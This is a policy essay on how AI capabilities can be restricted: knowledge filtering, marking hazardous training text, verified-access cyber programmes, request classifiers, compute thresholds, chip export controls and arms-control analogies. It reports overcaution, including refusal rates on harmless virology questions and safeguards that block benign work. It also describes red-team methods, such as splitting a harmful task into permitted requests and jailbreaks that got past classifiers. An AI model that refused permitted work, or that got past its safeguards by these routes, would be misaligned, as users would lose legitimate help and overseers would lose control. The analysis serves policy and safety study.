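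Filtering protects less when someone can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model. For each question, they gave their filtered models the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply such documents automatically.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can also read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring because a capable model could find and explain papers that a novice would not understand. Filtering should help most when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find or takes practice to apply. It probably helps less with hacking, where the most important document is often the target's own code, which the user can give to the model.

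### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

Even in biology, a filter that doesn't affect most users can remove what a virologist needs. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, mapped one model's internal activity as it processed ordinary virology questions and hazardous biology questions. About 43 per cent of the ordinary questions fell inside the area that held 90 per cent of the hazardous ones. The two groups were clearly not far apart, although the map had only two dimensions and may exaggerate the overlap.

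Lee and colleagues propose keeping the hazardous text and marking it. They put a special token in front of hazardous sentences, continued training the model on them, and then taught it to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company that runs the model never adds the token for public users, so the model refuses hazardous questions by default.

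The table shows their results for a model with 14 billion weights. The ordinary questions cover biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Method | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 80% |
| Refusal training alone | 2% | 48% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 23% | 73% |
| Marking | 18% | 74% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent, but a model that often refuses can score lower because a refusal counts as a failure to answer. When the questions had no answer options, the marked model refused 88 per cent of the hazardous ones and 30 per cent of the ordinary virology ones. With refusal training alone, the figures were 95 and 48 per cent. The marked model was therefore less of a burden on virologists, though it still often refused their questions. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to cybersecurity and again found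 that it struck a better balance than the alternatives.

They argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows what it is refusing. To test this, they trained some models on wrong answers to the hazardous questions. Models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge tended to be better at telling which questions to refuse, although the relationship was moderate. If they are right, filtering a model's knowledge could make its refusals less precise. Rathi and Radford's results were more mixed. A model trained with their strictest token filter learned to refuse medical questions without refusing others, but a model trained on filtered documents struggled to tell the two kinds apart.

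Marking is a better form of refusal, but it leaves the dangerous ability in the model. It suits only companies that keep control of the weights, and Lee and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their claims.

### Use by leading laboratories in late 2026

Most leading laboratories use some basic data filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

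*Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work. As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have announced a released model that uses token-level filtering for dangerous subjects or removable modules like GRAM's. Anthropic has shown interest in both methods, since some of its researchers worked on them.

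The published experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and the results might not hold for larger models. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed. Roland and colleagues add that GRAM would complicate training a commercial model, and they do not know whether later stages of training would weaken the separation.

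Another obstacle is that developers have to choose what to filter, or which modules to build, before they train a model and find out what it can do. Unlearning is attractive because developers can apply it after a test reveals a dangerous ability. Proud and Fram looked for a method of this kind, but none they tested was selective and durable enough to make an open-weight release safe on its own.

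## Can AI be restricted by user, by use or by computing power instead?

A company that leaves a dangerous capability in an AI model can still limit who uses it and what they use it for. A government can also impose duties on any developer that trains a model with enough computing power. Anthropic limits both users and uses for a single model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which blocks fewer.

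These blocks restrict a considerable capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With some of the browser's defences removed, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. A security team could use the same skill to find out which flaws to repair first.

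### Checking the user

Managed access means giving a capability only to users the provider has checked or approved. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic and Google run similar programmes. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak security products, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

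| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, security work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus staff background checks and proof of testing work | Authorised attacks on systems, writing attack tools |
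| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and a specialised cyber model |
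| Google, Fairwind | Governments and selected partners | Security history and ethical record | A specialised cyber model for defence and research |

The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual who wants Anthropic's Defense Access shows a government photo ID and describes the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small testing firm without recognised credentials that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent client work. OpenAI makes individuals log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, so that a thief cannot easily take over an approved account.

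Approval loosens the safeguards without removing them. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, unless an organisation has Red approval, and even then the organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a family of models for biologists. The Discovery tier has stricter monitoring and covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while the Research tier covers more advanced work. Approved organisations may use the models only internally. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, but its separate plan for academic laboratories is limited to American universities.

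Most of the evidence that these programmes help defenders comes from the companies. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says that Google's programme has more than 650 partners and can produce tested fixes in minutes instead of weeks. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that in March 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released fixes for flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Those fixes are a concrete benefit, but Opus 4.6 was on general sale, so they are little evidence for the value of restricting access. The stronger argument for managed access is that it gives defenders a head start. Measuring that head start would require knowing which flaws defenders fixed before attackers could find them.

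The people left out include some defenders. When Google announced an earlier cyber model in July 2026, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that most organisations could not use it and that Google had not published its selection criteria. Anthropic has been more open about its reasons. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest hospital security team could therefore be refused access because of the country it works in.

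Companies can check who a user is fairly well, but identity is only a rough guide to whether that user will cause harm. A criminal would struggle to fake a long record of security work, but a dishonest employee of an approved company might already have one. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for most approved users to help it detect misuse and withdraw access. Before it does, a user may already have written an attack with the model and copied the attack elsewhere. The burden on lawful users is modest for a large company with a security department but much heavier for an independent researcher whose work involves testing attacks, because neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor Daybreak Red accepts applications from individuals.

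### Judging each request

Most people never apply for special access, so companies also have to judge individual requests. Many train their models to refuse requests that break their usage policies and also use classifiers, separate AI systems that flag conversations to block.

Anthropic's cyber classifier for Fable 5.1 works in two stages. A simple detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request, so a lawful user who is wrongly blocked usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

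Restricting AI by use is difficult because a request may not reveal its purpose. The owner of a program and a thief can use the same words to ask whether it has a weakness. A user can claim to have permission to test a system, but the model usually cannot check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of its models.

A user can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of work. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as repairing a flaw or explaining a documented feature. Blocking those requests would have stopped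 ordinary programmers too.

Anthropic partly gets around this by using an observable marker. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which people write programs, but not in compiled code, the form in which companies usually sell them. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The marker is sensible, but it leads to both kinds of error. It hinders a researcher who wants to check a commercial product on behalf of its users, and it lets an attacker study open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

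*Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, gives error rates for single requests. The table applies them to a hypothetical million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (0.73%) | 7,100 (0.71%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 (2.16%) | 600 (0.06%) |

Mythos Preview would refuse about 450 fewer harmless requests for each extra harmful one it missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on which harmful requests it missed. Nearly all the difference came from questions about illegal or controlled drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. Most such answers would presumably do much less damage than help with a dangerous pathogen, so an overall rate can be misleading. The figures also cover only the model's own responses to test questions,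 and a determined attacker would try harder to get harmful answers.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved a perfect or nearly perfect score on a test of known types of cyber harm, but admits that they will block some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution". *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release, highlights a footnote in which Anthropic says Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computing tasks, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users of Fable 5 to a weaker model.

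Better classifiers can reduce these drawbacks. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If that is right, Anthropic has found a better marker of harmful use rather than just applying the old one less strictly.

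A weakness in a classifier can affect every user of the model. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both models had returned by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the blocked requests would give Anthropic a good reason to investigate the account.

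A company that runs the model itself can easily observe requests, and a classifier can act before the user gets an answer. The main weakness of this approach is that the text of a request is only a rough guide to whether it will lead to harm. Also checking who the user is helps, because a request to write an attack tool is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a registered testing firm.

### Counting computation

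A rule based on computing power does not require anyone to guess a user's purpose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

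California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law bans a model for crossing its threshold. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it must do some testing and paperwork, which is a small burden for a company that can afford so much computing.

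Developers can estimate the total in advance. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That puts it above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about two weeks to reach 10^25 operations and nearly five months to reach 10^26. A government can therefore learn of a model before it exists, much earlier than a classifier can detect a harmful request. But outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre is computing, so regulators still depend largely on developers' reports.

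The computing power used to train a model is a much weaker guide to harm. More training tends to make a model better at everything, including law, poetry and hacking, and regulators can't tell from the amount of computing power which of these its users want. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to correct for this. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 operations, well above the biological threshold but far below the general one.

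The lower threshold made the rule more sensitive to one kind of danger, but it would have covered a model for designing medicines as readily as one for designing toxins. It would not have applied to a chatbot trained on every virology textbook, because most of the chatbot's training data would not have been biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Any fixed computing threshold also goes out of date, as the limits on encryption keys did. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A capability that first took 10^26 operations would then take about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

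DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how this can happen. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1, yet DeepSeek reported better results on most of the tests it ran on both models.

Regulators can adjust a computing threshold, but they first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as chips become cheaper and more developers cross it. One meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve, and it will then catch more and more harmless models. The European Commission has some flexibility because it can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it. California's Department of Technology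 must recommend any changes to the state's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

### Limits on chips

Export controls act earlier still, on the chips needed for training. The American rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which chips exchange data. The rules measured processing power by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each calculation, and set the threshold at 4,800.

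Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with a version called the A800 that kept the processing power but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test and added one based on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it useful for running already trained models. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again that summer.

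In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules further. It had generally presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China, but it began reviewing applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, qualified, subject to conditions on the buyer and the number sold. The newer B200, which scores about 36,000, did not qualify.

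Export controls on chips meet two of the tests well, because officials can measure a chip's computing power precisely and inspect shipments, and a buyer needs months to turn thousands of chips into a working data centre. But the same chip can train AI for weapons or for translation. The controls separate users mainly by country, so they burden harmless Chinese companies and don't restrict American criminals. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries and bought Chinese alternatives. The controls may slow a rival's overall progress in AI, which is one of their aims, but they are poorly suited to stopping a particular misuse.

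### When anyone can download the model

Restrictions by user and by use stop working once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy without an account or a classifier. A licence can still forbid harmful uses, but the publisher usually cannot see what people do with their copies, and it cannot recall them if a new danger appears.

Rules on computing power work better, because training comes before release and still takes many chips. A government could require tests before a developer publishes a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from part of its paperwork, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. After publication, limits on computing power offer much less control, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

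The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of these models in American business. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies using them. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report calls their spread a security risk and warns that removing them later would take years. It recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative.

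That last recommendation shows that the chairs object mainly to where the models come from, not to open release. A ban in federal contracts could protect the government from a hidden fault or from dependence on a foreign supplier. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model, and American open models would give criminals another choice.

Supporters of open release argue that the risk of an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this "marginal risk" and found that existing research was not good enough to measure it for most kinds of misuse. The paper also points out that outside researchers can examine open models, and that these models spread power beyond a few companies. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company,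 or a researcher whom Anthropic has turned down, can run an open model privately.

This argument is strongest for abilities that are already widespread. It is weaker for a model that can do something no earlier open model could, because the first release creates the marginal risk and developers can then claim that later releases add little. Managed access can delay that first release only until another developer publishes a comparable model. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so Google's 650 partners may have only that long to repair the flaws its cyber model finds.

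## Is AI more like uranium or more like encryption?

A trained AI model is more like encryption software, because anyone with a copy can duplicate it and use it for almost anything. The chips used to train it are more like uranium, because very few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. People who disagree about whether AI can be controlled are often thinking about different parts of it, some about the models and others about the chips.

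| | Who can make it | Can people copy it? | What a measurement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Operators of enrichment plants | No | How close it is to weapon grade |
| Advanced AI chips | A few companies | No | How fast they compute, but not what they are for |
| A trained AI model | Companies with thousands of chips | Yes, if they have the weights | What it can do in tests, but not what a user intends |
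| Encryption software | Small teams of programmers | Yes | How hard it is to break, but not what it hides |

The encryption comparison is weakest before a company releases a model's weights, because the company can still control who uses the model and how. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips, whereas a few programmers with ordinary computers could write a strong encryption program in the 1990s.

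Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

### Limits on military AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be too hard to separate from civilian AI for a traditional arms control treaty to work. Any sign of a system's military purpose would probably lie deep in its software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But governments and companies are likely to use AI in many other weapons and products, and they would fear that inspections would expose those too.

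Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on behaviour instead of capability. States would agree on rules of conduct and watch for violations, without checking what others had built. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of rules for how crewless naval vessels behave near other ships. Another navy could see whether a vessel followed them, whatever software it ran.

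Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a drone boat sails too close to a destroyer, but it is much less so for nuclear weapons, where a rival also could not observe what part AI played in a decision to launch. Rules on wartime behaviour can also collapse by accident. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

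Lamberth and Scharre think governments could also ban particular weapons. They think banning all military AI would be as impractical as banning industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century, but governments of that era did restrict exploding bullets and poison gas. A ban could cover features that outsiders can see, so that cheating would be visible. For example, if governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, because an observer cannot tell a "smart" one from a "dumb" one. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

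A ban can easily be too narrow. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only if it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters, was technically allowed. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds mostly with weapons that armies don't value much. Armed forces may be least willing to give up the AI weapons that their governments most want to limit.

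Hickey is less pessimistic than Vaynman and Volpe about distinguishing military from civilian AI, at least at some stages. A model's abilities reveal little about whether its purpose is military, because one trained for medical diagnosis could also help treat soldiers on a battlefield. But an army may have to connect the model to military hardware, test it and make it work with existing systems. The longer this work takes, the more easily rivals can notice it, although Hickey expects general-purpose models to make this adaptation cheaper.

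Politics also affects what governments will agree to inspect. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, analyses 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Nuclear weapons did not become harder to inspect after 1999, so technology alone is a poor explanation for the decline.

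Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements had no oversight. Wan and colleagues, who did the work during a two-day research event, call this a political choice. It sometimes was, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors because warships were easy to recognise.

One proposal for autonomous weapons is to follow the method that produced the treaty on cluster munitions. Willing countries committed to a goal, set a two-year deadline and made decisions by vote, so no single government could block the result. The treaty was signed by 111 countries, but not by the United States, Russia or China, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable without binding the countries most able to build them.

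### Whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material

Many proposals for governing AI copy the controls on nuclear materials, which restrict an ingredient, because banning a weapon would not keep a powerful AI model away from a criminal. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that this will not work because AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which succeeds only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

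Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML. But Kahn and Horowitz cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and think Chinese companies may eventually catch up. They add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Withholding the best chips achieves less if a slightly weaker open model is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

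Kahn and Horowitz would rather rely on organisations that set standards for particular fields, such as medicine and aviation. Those standards could make a hospital's AI safer, but a criminal would have no reason to follow them.

The contrast with uranium is also less sharp than they suggest. Enriched uranium is a manufactured product too, and Iran learned to make it despite export controls. Nuclear controls have sometimes only delayed a determined government, and Kahn and Horowitz expect the same of chip controls.

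Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips could serve as the controllable ingredient for AI, as uranium does for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes an international agency to check how countries regulate the training of the most powerful models, backed by an agreement to supply advanced chips only to countries that pass. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks, in which they could count chips as nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies.

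Chip controls can also tolerate small leaks. Someone who obtained highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 might have enough for a bomb. A smuggler with 1,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about eight years to train a model that requires 10^26 operations. For this reason, Lamberth and Scharre argue that even a "leaky" system could work.

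The advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months. If that rate holds, a smuggler who waited two years could match the same model in about one year of training. Computing power can therefore remain scarce for training the newest models while becoming plentiful enough to reproduce abilities that were new a few years ago.

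Nobody knows how long computing power will stay scarce, even for the newest models. Belfield expects leading training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if past trends continue, which would keep the number of developers small. But Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less attractive if extra computing stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Lamberth and Scharre see opposing trends in the supply of chips. Chip factories are so expensive that few companies can build them, but the United States and China are both subsidising new ones.

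### Scarce does not mean separable

A government may be able to control who gets AI chips but still be unable to block only their harmful uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many uses, so strict control would mean monitoring what ordinary people and businesses do with them.

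The post's author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect only the excessively risky uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. One expert's failed search does not settle the matter, but anyone who proposes strict chip controls should be able to explain how the controls would spare harmless users. The author supports some export controls and customer checks, but fears that whoever ran a much stricter system could use it to create a permanent authoritarian society.

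This objection is strongest when the target is a particular misuse, such as fraud or a cyberattack, and weaker when the target is a model's general power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing the development of AI that is smarter than humans at every mental task. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would have little need to know whether a huge training run was meant for medicine or for war. The limit would still stop beneficial work, and its supporters would have to show that the danger justified the loss. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

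Rival governments may also suspect that chip controls are meant to preserve another country's lead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A chip agreement run by the countries that already have the chips could meet the same response.

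### Can inspectors check AI without learning its secrets?

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been able to settle a narrow question with a physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

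According to Fujimoto and Benz, no instrument can examine an AI model and show in advance whether it will cause harm, and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to convince experts in general. A government could also pass an inspection and then change the software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that would alert inspectors to any change, but they warn that if an army updated its software for an innocent reason on the eve of a conflict, the alert could make other countries think it was cheating.

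Chips are easier to check than models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Inside, inspectors would probably install their own cameras to see whether anyone added, removed or altered chips.

Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

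These methods protect secrets by revealing very little. They could help enforce a limit on the amount of computing, so Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about that kind of agreement. But the methods could not show whether a declared training run was for a weapon, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe had in mind.

### Resilience when there is no workable line

If nobody can find a workable line between harmful and beneficial uses, governments can still try to make misuse less damaging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to depend on keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

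*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the attack without limiting lawful uses of AI. The essay favours screening purchases of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons.

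The essay also argues that restricting AI to a few suppliers can make society more fragile. If many services depend on the same model, one flaw can expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

The case for resilience is strongest for harms that people can recover from, such as fraud or a broken website. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, because the first successful attack might kill thousands of people before the defences improved. Defenders also have to keep up with new uses of AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

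Some ways of building resilience conflict with control. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models, partly so that defenders have good tools, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. Other measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not such an AI is ever built.

Resilience can also make a temporary restriction more useful, because defenders can use the delay to repair weaknesses. The delay helps much less when nobody can repair the weakness or withstand the harm. If the harmful uses in such a case can't be separated from the beneficial ones, governments have to either accept the risk or adopt a restriction that also stops much useful work.
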